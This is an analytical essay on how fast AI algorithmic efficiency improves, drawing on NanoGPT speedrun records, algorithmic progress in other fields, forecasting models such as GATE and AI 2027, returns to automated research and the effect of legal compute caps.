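Each g is the logarithm of the gain that a method brings once developers have fully exploited it, minus any overlap with earlier methods. Each S(t) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0, before anyone uses the method, to 1, when it is fully exploited. The sum can grow without limit even though each term is bounded.

If λ new methods arrive in an average year, and their average log gain is ḡ, then over a long period

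growth rate of ln E = λ × ḡ

A steady exponential needs the arrival rate of new methods multiplied by their average gain to stay constant. The simplest case is when both are constant, though more frequent gains could also make up for smaller ones. The time each method takes to mature affects only how smooth the total looks. If several new methods arrive while an old one is still maturing, their curves overlap and the total can look like a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

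An endless supply of new methods does not guarantee steady exponential growth in efficiency. If one method arrives every year, the first gives 2×, and each later log gain is 10% smaller than the one before, the combined gain never exceeds 2¹⁰, or 1,024×. If the log gain of the nth method is instead 1/n times that of the first, the combined gain has no upper limit, but it grows far more slowly than an exponential. Going from 10 methods to 100 raises efficiency only about fivefold, and so does going from 100 to 1,000.

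### How often gains would have to arrive

If E grows 3× a year, ln E rises by ln 3, or 1.10, each year. Dividing 1.10 by the natural log of a single gain gives the number of gains needed each year. The table shows this number for Amodei's three sizes of compute multiplier. Its last column assumes that discoveries come at random but at a constant average rate (a Poisson process).

| Size of each gain | Gains needed for 3× a year | Total after five years, within one standard deviation |
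|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 6 a year | 90× to 660× |
| 2× | 1.6 a year | 35× to 1,700× |
| 10× | one every 2.1 years | 7× to 8,500× |

In all three cases, the geometric average after five years is 3⁵, or 243×. The spread is wider when gains are larger and rarer, because the number of discoveries has a standard deviation equal to the square root of its average. With gains of 1.2×, there are 30 discoveries in five years on average, give or take 5.5, and an extra 5.5 discoveries multiply the total by 2.7. With gains of 10×, the average is 2.4 discoveries, give or take 1.5, and an extra 1.5 discoveries multiply the total by 35.

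When progress comes from rare, large gains, a short record is therefore a poor guide to the growth rate. If efficiency grew by an average of 3× a year, all of it from gains of 10×, there would be a 9% chance of no progress in five years and a 22% chance of at least 10,000×. From different five-year periods of the same process, one forecaster could conclude that efficiency doesn't grow and another that it grows by more than 6× a year. Estimating the logarithmic growth rate to within 10% requires observing about 100 gains. At 3× a year, that would take 17 years if each gain were 1.2×, and 210 years if each were 10×.

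A mixture of small and large gains behaves much more like the large ones. If half of the log growth came from gains of 1.2× and half from gains of 10×, the large gains would account for 93% of the variance, and the five-year range would be about 18× to 3,300×. The controlled experiments suggest roughly this kind of mixture, with many small improvements to the Transformer and an occasional change as large as the Transformer.

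### Why early data cannot show a ceiling

Even without any randomness, a curve that will level off can look exponential for years. Suppose efficiency starts at 1, grows at first by 3× a year, and has a ceiling K. The standard S-shaped curve, the logistic, is then

E(t) = K × 3^t / (K − 1 + 3^t)

While 3^t is small compared with K, this is almost exactly 3^t.

| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000,000× | Ceiling of 10,000× |
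|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243× | 243× | 237× |
| 8 | 6,561× | 6,518× | 3,962× |
| 10 | 59,049× | 55,757× | 8,552× |
| 15 | 14 million× | 930,000× | 9,993× |

After five years the three curves differ by less than 3%, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in estimates of total efficiency, often a factor of ten or more. With the higher ceiling, the gap is still only 6% after ten years, but growth has almost stopped by year fifteen.

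A slowdown is especially hard to detect in a logistic curve because it comes so late. Growth might instead slow gradually, with its rate proportional to the share of the log gain still to come. With a ceiling of 1,000,000×, efficiency would then reach 93× after five years, an average of 2.5× a year, instead of the 243× that steady growth of 3× a year would give. Good data would show that difference, but the interval that Ho and colleagues published for language models, 1.8× to 6.3× a year, contains both rates, and their test for a change of rate was weak.

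### Two years of the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a useful test because the target loss, the text and the eight Nvidia H100 chips all stay the same. Trendshift's *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the project's own page, gives dated records up to May 2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, by one of the contestants, covers the months after that, and METR (2026) analysed all 77 records up to March 2026. Expressed as yearly rates, the speedups were:

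| Period | Record time in minutes | Gain | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May to 19 November 2024 | 45 to 5.03 | 8.9× | 97× |
| 19 November 2024 to 26 January 2025 | 5.03 to 2.93 | 1.7× | 18× |
| 26 January to 25 May 2025 | 3.01 to 2.98 | 1.01× | 1.04× |
| July to about October 2025 | 2.98 to 2.33 | 1.3× | 2.7× |
| About October 2025 to March 2026 | 2.33 to 1.43 | 1.6× | about 3× |

The third row starts above 2.93 because the organisers changed the timing rules and software, then retimed the January record. By late May 2026, the record was about 81.8 seconds, 33 times faster than at the start, according to *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), an account by a team of students.

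A constant yearly rate fits this history badly. The history also shows how easily observers can mistake a pause for a limit. In early 2025, the record barely moved for months, and a commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recalled that people had thought the contest was saturated after its 15-fold improvement. The record time then halved in under a year. The restart owed much to the contestant who wrote the post, a hobbyist who doesn't work in AI and came up with most of that summer's improvements. Because the pace of improvement depended so much on one person's spare time, it cannot be a function of the date alone.

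Progress continued at 18× a year for ten weeks after record 12, set in November 2024, and stalled only in late January. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* placed the slowdown much earlier, at record 12, quoting a chatbot's summary of a statistical test for breaks in a trend. That test measured progress per record, though the commenter did point out that progress over calendar time was very uneven.

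The average gain per record has fallen. The 19 records after the first, up to mid-January 2025, each made training about 1.15 times faster on average. From the retimed record 21 to record 77, the average was only 1.013 times. According to the chatbot's summary, record times fall as a power of the record number, which is the case above in which log gains shrink as 1/n. Contestants partly compensated by setting records more often, about five a month after May 2025 compared with fewer than three before the standstill. To sustain an exponential this way, they would have to keep setting records faster and faster.

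Much of the early burst came from ideas that already existed. METR, with the help of an AI model, sorted the ideas by origin and found that techniques taken directly from existing papers or software contributed a factor of 6.7 to the 31× speedup, adapted techniques a factor of 3.0, and new inventions a factor of 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records, the one that introduced Muon, relied on an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Contestants first used up the known ideas and then depended on new ones, so the rate in the first eight months is a poor measure of how fast people invent.

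Ceilings on utilisation seem to have had little effect. Gundlach estimates, partly with AI tools, that sources other than fewer operations contributed only about 1.1× between 2024 and 2026. That looks low, because upgrading PyTorch, the library the code runs on, alone cut the time from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes, a gain of 1.09×, though other changes may have reduced utilisation at the same time. Either way, most of the gain came from needing less computation, and the ceiling argument does not apply to that.

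The students report trying a couple of dozen ideas from recent research to improve an already well-tuned method, including new optimisers, activation functions and training schedules. Most made things worse. Several of the optimisers keep slow running averages that need more steps to become useful than the roughly 1,500 in the whole run. Training on short sequences of text first and lengthening them in stages saved time per step, but the software had to recompile the program at each change of length, which took more time than the shorter sequences saved.

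The change that worked removes the part of each attention step's output that repeats what the model already holds about the current token. A version with a fixed strength just missed the target loss. The students then let the model learn how strongly to apply the correction in each attention head, which added only 36 parameters. This lowered the loss enough to drop 30 training steps and cut the time by 0.6 seconds, or 0.7%. They concluded that a replacement has to outperform a component that experts have tuned for months, whereas an addition only has to improve on the model without it. In terms of the equation, most of the existing S-curves were nearly flat, and progress came from starting a new one.

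Gains also become harder to verify as they shrink. The students' loss varied by about 0.0014 between identical runs, so they usually needed eight or ten runs to judge an idea. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many runs. AI agents could do some of this work. Prime Intellect, an AI company that let agents compete on their own, found them very good at searching through settings and combining known methods. But the agents struggled to think of new ideas and needed new records set by humans to keep improving. If that remains true, agents will raise the number of small gains more than the number of large ones.

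### Progress in other fields

Older kinds of software have longer records. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) summarises *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a 2013 report by Katja Grace. She found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from better hardware, and that they usually came in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve over several years. The playing strength of chess programs rose by around 50 Elo points a year for four decades, with about half of the gain coming from hardware. Go programs improved by about one handicap stone a year for three decades.

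These histories are good evidence that small gains can keep coming for a long time, but a steady rise in playing strength implies a steady exponential in efficiency only if every doubling of computation adds the same number of rating points. In Go, each doubling added fewer points than the last, so a steady rise in rating would mean that efficiency was growing faster than exponentially.

In competitions, solvers for Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, became 5 to 15% faster each year, which compounds to between 1.6× and 4× over ten years. Some programs for mixed-integer programming roughly doubled in speed each year, or about 1,000× over the same period. The 21-year benchmark that Hernandez and Brown reproduced, with a doubling every 13 months, implies a total speedup of nearly 700,000× on fixed hardware. So in at least one field, bounded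 gains have added up to a nearly steady exponential for two decades.

That case is weaker evidence because of how it was selected. AI Impacts quotes Grace's warning that mixed-integer programming drew attention because it had improved so much, and that other optimisation problems had a more uneven record. For satisfiability, surveys that chose their test problems afterwards found much faster progress than the competitions did. In Sherry and Thompson's survey, around half of all algorithm families hardly improved. Other fields therefore show that a steady exponential is possible but far from the usual outcome, and they are no evidence for 3× in particular.

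### How much room is left

If learning methods do share a ceiling, the human brain is one clue to how far away it is. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens sees 50,000 times as many as a person does, and one trained on 100 trillion sees 500,000 times as many.

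Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain has perhaps 20 times as many connections as a leading model has parameters. Patel argues that this cannot close the gap. In the Chinchilla law, the errors from too few parameters and too little data simply add. If a developer has divided computation between the two in the best way, the parameter error is β/α times the data error. An infinitely large model would have no parameter error, so for the same overall loss its data error could be larger by a factor of 1 + β/α. With the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the saving in data is

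(1 + 0.28/0.34)^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5×

which agrees with Patel's figure of about 10×. He concludes that people learn according to a different scaling curve altogether.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, posted on the forum LessWrong a week before Patel's essay, disputes the comparison. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has a brain shaped by evolution and has already spent years learning about objects, movement and other people, whereas many of the networks in such comparisons start from random numbers. The post also suggests that people learn partly by planning and rehearsing in their imagination, which language models do not yet do in the same way.

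Patel's essay answers some of this. The human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to store a trained model measured in terabytes, so evolution more likely supplied good settings and goals for learning than the knowledge itself. Even a fully trained model also needs far more examples than an educated adult to learn a new skill. In the comments on the LessWrong post, Byrnes adds that no known algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours after 18 years of general experience. The post's author replied that a much larger version of an existing system might come fairly close, given about two years of varied driving, and put the chance at 60%.

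The dispute about data matters less for algorithmic efficiency than it seems to, because a method can need less data without needing less computation. A method that needs a thousandth of the text but a thousand times as many parameters saves no computation. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, better algorithms could make models learn from less data, but most ways of doing so would probably require more computation than leading systems use now. The ratio of 50,000 or more is therefore not an estimate of the remaining efficiency gain.

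Byrnes also expects a large reduction in computation. He guesses that a future kind of AI could reach human level with a single gaming GPU, even counting its training, mainly because he thinks the brain does so little computation. Such a chip, performing 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for twenty years, would do about 6 × 10²² FLOP, some 1,600 times less than a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The guess is very uncertain, and nobody has built anything like the system he has in mind.

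Even this much room for improvement would not sustain a fast exponential for long. At 3× a year, a 1,600-fold gain would be used up in less than seven years and a million-fold gain in less than thirteen. For growth to continue at 3× a year for several more decades, the remaining gain would have to be far larger than any of these comparisons suggests.

### A quick ceiling or a long supply

Byrnes is interested in an older dispute about the same equation. He associates the view that gains quickly reach a ceiling with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In 2018, Christiano suggested that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, data and non-AI software of 2017, could plausibly have come close to the state of the art in machine learning within three years. That is 60 person-years of work, while the other side expects thousands. Byrnes says the claim goes further than his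 own, because Christiano makes no exception for changes of approach that are hard to discover.

In Byrnes's version of this view, each approach has a short, steep S-curve, and efficiency then stays nearly flat until somebody finds another approach. Growth would then come in rare, large jumps, as in the last row of the Poisson table, so the past average rate would be almost useless for predicting the next five years. If there is instead a long supply of small improvements, growth would resemble the row for 1.2× gains, and the past rate would be a much better predictor, provided the gains don't shrink.

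*True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, a programmer's essay, supports the idea of a long supply of gains with examples from ordinary software. Rewriting a biochemical simulation in a faster programming language took three days and made it about 100 times faster. In a widely used machine-learning library, changing the order of three loops cut a translation program from about 90 trillion steps to 10 million. Given such examples, the programmer finds the 44× gain in reaching AlexNet's accuracy unsurprising. The examples show that popular software can stay inefficient for years. But each is a single large correction to careless code, and developers who spend a fortune on every training run have more reason to find such mistakes early.

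The speedrun shows that people can miss available gains. METR reports that an AI agent discovered that one of the program's settings had had no effect for months, although dozens of people had been competing to speed the program up. People working part-time got a 15-fold gain in eight months, mostly from known ideas, as Christiano's view would predict. They then found another twofold gain after the contest had seemed finished, which fits the view that the supply of improvements is long, though this second gain took more than fifty records.

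## What forecasts assume, and what the evidence allows them to assume

Forecasters have to choose a rule for how efficiency will change, even though nobody knows how long researchers will keep finding new methods. The choice can move a forecast by many years. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, allowed for better algorithms, and arrived at a median date of about 2050 for human-level AI. In his Epoch AI essay, Ho repeats the writer Scott Alexander's point that this date may have been over a decade too late because Cotra assumed too little algorithmic progress.

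### Three formulas for efficiency

Let E be efficiency relative to a stated reference algorithm. The simplest rule is a fixed yearly factor g, applied for t years:

E = g^t

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* is an older example. Its baseline growth rate is 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5×) a year, with an 80% interval of about 1.8× to 6×. The baseline comes from Erdil and Besiroglu's study of image classifiers, and another setting adjusts it for other kinds of AI. A fixed factor is easy to use, but it gives the same E whatever happens to research budgets.

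The second rule makes efficiency depend on research effort. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation could affect the economy, uses this version:

growth rate of E = θ × I^λ × E^(−φ)

Here, I is yearly spending on software research and θ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much faster efficiency grows when spending rises, and is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ sets how much harder further gains become as efficiency rises.

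A third rule makes efficiency depend on training computation C:

E = k × C^a

where k is a constant. With a at zero, a gain is the same in small and large runs. For the Transformer measured against the LSTM, the scaling experiments gave an exponent of 0.39.

The second and third rules can overlap. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, research effort is the computation researchers use for experiments, excluding the final training run. A company could increase computation for experiments without increasing it for the final run, or the reverse.

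### What GATE and AI 2027 use

*GATE*'s default settings imply strong diminishing returns. With λ at 0.14, doubling research spending raises the growth rate of efficiency by only 10%. With φ at 0.32, each doubling of efficiency lowers that growth rate by 20%. Efficiency initially grows at a continuous rate of 0.70 a year, doubling about every twelve months. Research spending would have to grow about fivefold every year to keep that rate steady.

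*GATE* also includes a ceiling. The growth rate is multiplied by

(ln E_max − ln E) / ln E_max

where E starts at 1 and E_max is the highest efficiency that deep learning could reach. If E_max is 10,000, growth has lost half its speed from this factor alone by the time efficiency has risen 100-fold. With research spending held flat, the two effects together give a gain of about 8× after five years and 24× after ten. Steady growth at a continuous rate of 0.70 a year would give 33× and 1,100×.

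These defaults are partly guesswork, and *GATE* reports them inconsistently. Its table gives 0.0625 for λ and 10,000 for the ceiling, while the text gives 0.14 and 100,000. The published value of θ is consistent only with a λ of 0.14, so the table's figure is probably an error. *GATE* calls the ceiling highly speculative and allows values as low as 50 or as high as 100 million. One of its arguments is simply that four orders of magnitude of past progress make another four seem more likely than not.

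Gundlach and colleagues cite *GATE* as a forecast that assumes smooth exponential gains regardless of computation. Its equations don't support the "smooth exponential" part, since growth slows unless spending rises very fast. The part about computation is fair, because *GATE* acknowledges that its single measure of efficiency ignores differences between small and large training runs.

Their other example is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Its forecasts use different rules for different stages. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when AI could do all of a leading company's coding by extending the trend in METR's time horizon, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Eli Lifland gave a 45% chance to steady exponential growth, 45% to each doubling taking a tenth less time than the last, and 10% to each taking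 a tenth more. This is a trend over calendar time, but it is in what AI can do rather than in efficiency, and it combines the effects of algorithms, data and computation.

Their other method adds up the months it would take, at the 2024 pace of progress, to get from a benchmark of AI research tasks to real work. It then adjusts the total for AI speeding up the research. Jurkovic assumed that algorithms accounted for half of progress in 2024, so doubling the speed of algorithmic research would make overall progress only 1.5 times as fast. The forecasters later found a mistake in the code for these speed-ups. In their example, halfway to the coding milestone, the code gave a speed-up of 3.06× instead of the intended 1.87×. Correcting the mistake moved the median date by about nine months.

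The forecast did use fixed yearly factors for the years after 2028. A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that it assumed exponential growth at half the earlier rate, with computation growing 2.35× a year and algorithmic efficiency 1.5×. One of the forecasters replied that these were quick guesses with little effect on the median. The 1.5× also looks like half of the usual 3×, whereas halving the exponential growth rate would give √3, or about 1.7× a year. An update in May 2025 took its rates partly from *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), a set of rough notes that lists Ho and colleagues' result as 2.5× to 2.8× a year.

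The stage after full automation of coding works differently again. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, assumed no growth in training computation. They estimated how long human researchers would need to reach each milestone without AI help, then divided by how much AI would speed them up. In simplified form:

calendar time = time for humans alone / speed-up from AI

| Step | Humans alone (median) | Speed-up, start to end of step |
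|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5× to 25× |
| Superhuman researcher to far better researcher | 19 years | 25× to 250× |
| Far better researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250× to 2,000× |

The lengthening times in the middle column are a form of diminishing returns, but the speed-ups grow faster than the times do. This research-effort rule is based on judgement, not a fitted equation. The 80% interval for the last row runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

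Scale-dependent gains are a particular problem for this stage. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 30% chance that training a superhuman researcher would take substantially more computation than training the coder, unless better algorithms reduced the need. They guessed that humans alone would take about five years to find those algorithms. If much of the past progress behind such guesses came from growing training runs, five years may be too short when training runs aren't growing.

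The same forecasters replaced both models in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) still extends the time-horizon trend, but in terms of effective compute. It also allows growth in computation and labour to slow as chips, money and energy run short. In the model, each further gain takes more research effort than the last, and the supply of computation for experiments limits how much extra coding labour helps. With median settings, the predicted date for a superhuman coder moved from 2027 or 2028 to 2032. Most of that change came from a more careful treatment of how AI speeds up research, not from new data. The model has no separate term for improvements in data, which it treats as growing in proportion to improvements in algorithms.

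None of these recent models therefore uses a fixed yearly factor for efficiency throughout. They are closer to the second formula and do not include the third. Ho says he knows of no model of automated AI research that counts larger training runs as a source of efficiency gains.

### If growth in computation slows

The difference between the first and third formulas is easiest to see in a slowdown. Suppose that the computation in the largest training runs has been growing 4.1× a year, and that a shortage of chips, power or money cuts this to 1.5×. A fixed factor of 3× a year is unaffected. If efficiency instead grows as C^0.39, the yearly gain falls from about 1.7× to 1.5^0.39, or 1.17×, and at constant computation it stops altogether. After five years the forecasts are far apart:

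| Yearly growth in computation | Computation after five years | Efficiency gain at a fixed 3× | Efficiency gain as C^0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1× | 1,160× | 243× | 16× |
| 1.5× | 7.6× | 243× | 2.2× |
| None | 1× | 243× | 1× |

In the slowdown, effective compute grows about 1,800-fold under the fixed factor and 17-fold under the computation rule. Under the fixed factor, the slowdown reduces only the amount of computation, whereas under the computation rule it also reduces the efficiency gain, because smaller runs benefit less from the same algorithm.

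The 17-fold figure isn't a realistic forecast, because the example includes no new inventions. Researchers would presumably keep finding better optimisers and filtering text during a slowdown. If new methods and data added 1.5× a year at any scale, the total yearly gain would fall from 2.6× to 1.8×, or to 1.5× if computation stopped growing. Gains from new methods and data can be large, as when GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with what was probably a smaller training run.

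The exponent *a* is also defined relative to the LSTM, an algorithm that no longer matters to a company that trains Transformers. A forecast of next year's models would need an exponent for today's methods relative to slightly older ones, which could be close to zero, or even negative for some changes. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that filtering text helps small training runs but that with enough computation it is best not to filter.

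Reinforcement learning may show the opposite pattern. A model has to succeed sometimes before training can reward its successes, and Forethought notes that small models level off much lower than large ones. But nobody has published a curve showing how the gain from reinforcement learning varies with the amount of computation, so forecasters have no exponent to use.

A slowdown would also affect discovery. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose gain grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers with less computation could overlook it. This would reduce the 1.5× in the example too, though no one has measured by how much.

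### Returns to research effort

The research-effort formula matters most to the debate over whether automated AI research would feed on itself. Better algorithms would produce more or better AI researchers, who would then find better algorithms, without anyone buying more chips. Whether this speeds up or dies away depends on the *returns to research effort*, r. If R is all the research effort so far, then

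E = k × R^r

so each doubling of R multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that twice the efficiency means twice as much research each year from the same chips. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the next three take about 8, 6 and 4 months. If r is 0.5, they take 2, 4 and 8 years. At r = 1 every doubling takes a year, so this is the threshold between acceleration and slowdown. A steady exponential would be the exception, since it needs r to be exactly 1.

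The calculation generously assumes that better training methods also make models more efficient to run. That isn't necessarily true, and as Ho notes, the number of AI researchers depends on running efficiency, which is separate from training efficiency.

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. *GATE* uses about 1.25 for the return to researchers' labour, based on several kinds of software, including computer vision and chess programs. Each extra dollar buys less additional labour than the last, so *GATE* multiplies λ by 0.35, which gives a return to spending of 0.14/0.32, or 0.44. The same evidence therefore puts r above the threshold of 1 if research depends on labour, but well below it if research depends on money. Automated researchers could make labour cheap, but they would still need chips for their experiments.

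Ho thinks existing estimates of r need two corrections, which work in opposite directions. The first, which he credits to Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, is to the yearly efficiency gain. The estimates assume 3×, while Ho guesses about 10×. If the same amount of research produced faster progress, each unit of research achieved more, so r should be higher. Ho says it should rise several-fold, but because r compares growth rates, the factor is ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1. An estimate of 1.0 would become 2.1. Across Ho's range for the yearly gain, 2× to 50×, the same estimate would become anywhere from 0.6 to 3.6.

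The second correction is to remove gains that came from larger training runs but are counted in the estimates as the result of research. For example, the Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM contributes 1.7× a year, which on a logarithmic scale is half of a total gain of 3× a year. Removing it would cut an estimate of r from 1.0 to 0.5. Applying both corrections, with a total gain of 10× a year, would give 1.6. The result therefore depends on the total rate and the share due to scale, and nobody knows either number well.

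After weighing both, Ho thinks a self-sustaining acceleration is less likely than he had thought, though he doesn't rule it out. He suspects that inventions with a large benefit at fixed computation are hard to find, since otherwise researchers would have found more of them already. But if most recent progress came from better data, he thinks automated researchers might still make much more progress by building better training environments. He gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as five orders of magnitude of progress in a year.

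Forethought argues that scale-dependence could either lower or raise the odds. Progress at constant computation was slower in the past than people believed, so it will probably be slower in future, which lowers the odds. But scale-dependence also makes the past a worse guide, which could raise them. If each level of computation makes a new set of methods worth finding, the set available at 10³² FLOP could be much richer than the one at 10²⁷. Automated researchers who started work after such a build-up might find many gains that nobody can see today.

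The first argument is better supported because it is based on measured gains, while the second concerns methods that no one has found. Forethought supports the second only with analogies, such as the human brain, which is largely a scaled-up primate brain but can do things no other primate brain can. The second argument is still a good reason not to be confident in a low estimate.

### What automated researchers would need

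More researchers help only if they can divide the work. Before converting labour to money, *GATE* uses a λ of 0.4, taken from chess software. At that value, a thousand times as many researchers would raise the growth rate of efficiency about 16-fold. Phil Trammell, in a July 2026 report in Epoch AI's research collection *AI software progress*, thinks such models leave something out. He argues that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may be capped by how well they can split up tasks, coordinate and recombine the results.

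There is still little data from actual use. The same collection reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged code that would normally take very high effort on about 2% of their working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. This is a sign that AI is helping programmers get more done. It is weak evidence about r, because it measures code produced, and the computation needed to train a model to a given performance may have fallen no faster as a result.

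Experiments also need chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much computation researchers had used to develop 36 of the pretraining methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, by adding up every training run reported in the original papers. Developing the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs. Nine of the methods needed hardly any computation, because they do the same calculation more efficiently and engineers could test them without training a whole model.

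Among the others, the computation used grew 2.5× a year, while the computation a dollar buys grew only about 1.3× a year. Even so, Barnett found that a limit equal to GPT-2's training computation, or to eight H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half of the methods. He concludes that limits on computation alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His method has biases in both directions. The papers leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the methods took more computation to develop than he estimates. But researchers short of computation would have used it more carefully and might have needed less. More seriously, he counts methods without weighing their gains. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A laboratory limited to eight chips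 might find half of the methods but be unable to tell which were worth using.

The Transformer also shows why Barnett's result is compatible with scale-dependent gains. Developing it took little compute, but most of its advantage over the LSTM appeared in the far larger runs that followed. The compute needed to develop new methods is rising. If the trends in Barnett's data continue, the median method in 2028, excluding those that need hardly any compute, will take about 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, and the median hardware will be about 1,000 H100s.

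### A legal cap on training runs

Some proposals for restraining AI would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model. Forethought discusses one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which recommends a maximum of 10²⁴ FLOP. As algorithms improve, a run at the limit can match what used to need a larger one. The time until it matches a run that would once have taken 10²⁵ FLOP is

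ln 10 / ln g

A tenfold efficiency gain takes 2.1 years at 3× a year and 8.8 years at 1.3×. Matching 10²⁶ FLOP requires a hundredfold gain, which takes twice as long, 4.2 or 17.5 years. Whether a cap provides a delay of a few years or most of two decades therefore depends on the assumed rate.

The proposal assumes that algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year. Partly for that reason, it would also restrict research on algorithms, a measure it calls "controversial and normally a bad idea". Forethought replies that the 3× figure comes from a period when training runs were growing. Under a cap they could not grow, so gains that depend on larger runs would stop. The cap would then last longer than the proposal assumes, and there would be less need to restrict research.

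This is a good argument about discovering new methods from scratch, but it doesn't cover copying. Unless the rules forbade it, developers under a cap could still train on the outputs of existing, more capable models. Estimates of catch-up progress include the benefit of doing this. At MIRI's median of 16× a year, a run at the cap would match an earlier 10²⁵ FLOP run after ten months. Better post-training could also shorten that time. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, thinks that slowing algorithmic progress would require combining caps with other measures, such as legal frameworks.

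The opposite policy is to let training runs grow while slowing research on algorithms. Forethought attributes a version of this to a proposal called AI 2040, in which the largest runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035. It doubts that such a plan could work, because good methods are easy to notice in larger runs. Gains from existing methods could also keep growing. If the exponent of 0.39 held over that range, which is far beyond any experiment, the Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM would grow another 220-fold without any new research.

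### Rules for using an efficiency rate

An efficiency rate is usable only if its reference algorithm and scale are stated. For a forecast of future models, the reference should be a method in use today. The forecast should also state whether the rate describes the leading models or those catching up with them, and whether it includes gains from data and post-training.

Forecasters should then check that they don't count any gain twice. Ho and colleagues estimated their 3× from years when training runs were growing fast, so it may already include gains from scale. Adding a term for larger runs to the 3× would count those gains again. Trends in time horizons or prices already include the effect of better algorithms, so adding a separate term for algorithmic progress would also count it twice.

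Forecasts should use a wide range of growth rates, and their results should span a correspondingly wide range. For pretraining, a lower end of about 1.5× a year is reasonable because it is the lower limit of Ho's revised interval and close to the 1.57× from the experiment that crossed old and new data with old and new recipes. A range of 1.5× to 6× a year gives a ten-year gain of between 58× and 60 million×. In a simulation, each run should draw one long-term rate and keep it. Drawing a new rate every year lets high and low values cancel out, which makes the total look much more certain than it is.

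Finally, the rate should respond to computation and research effort. A simple way to do this is to combine the second and third formulas:

yearly gain = c^a × e^r

where c is the yearly growth factor of training computation and e that of cumulative research effort. As an illustration, take a = 0.18, which is roughly what a gain from mixture-of-experts would need to rise from 2× at 10¹⁹ FLOP to 7× at 10²², and r = 1. If computation grows 4.1× a year and research effort doubles, efficiency grows 2.6× a year, close to the usual 3×. If computation grows 1.5× and effort 1.2×, the gain is 1.3×. Both values come from the same formula with the same exponents, and a forecaster who had fitted only the fast years could not have told it from a steady exponential.
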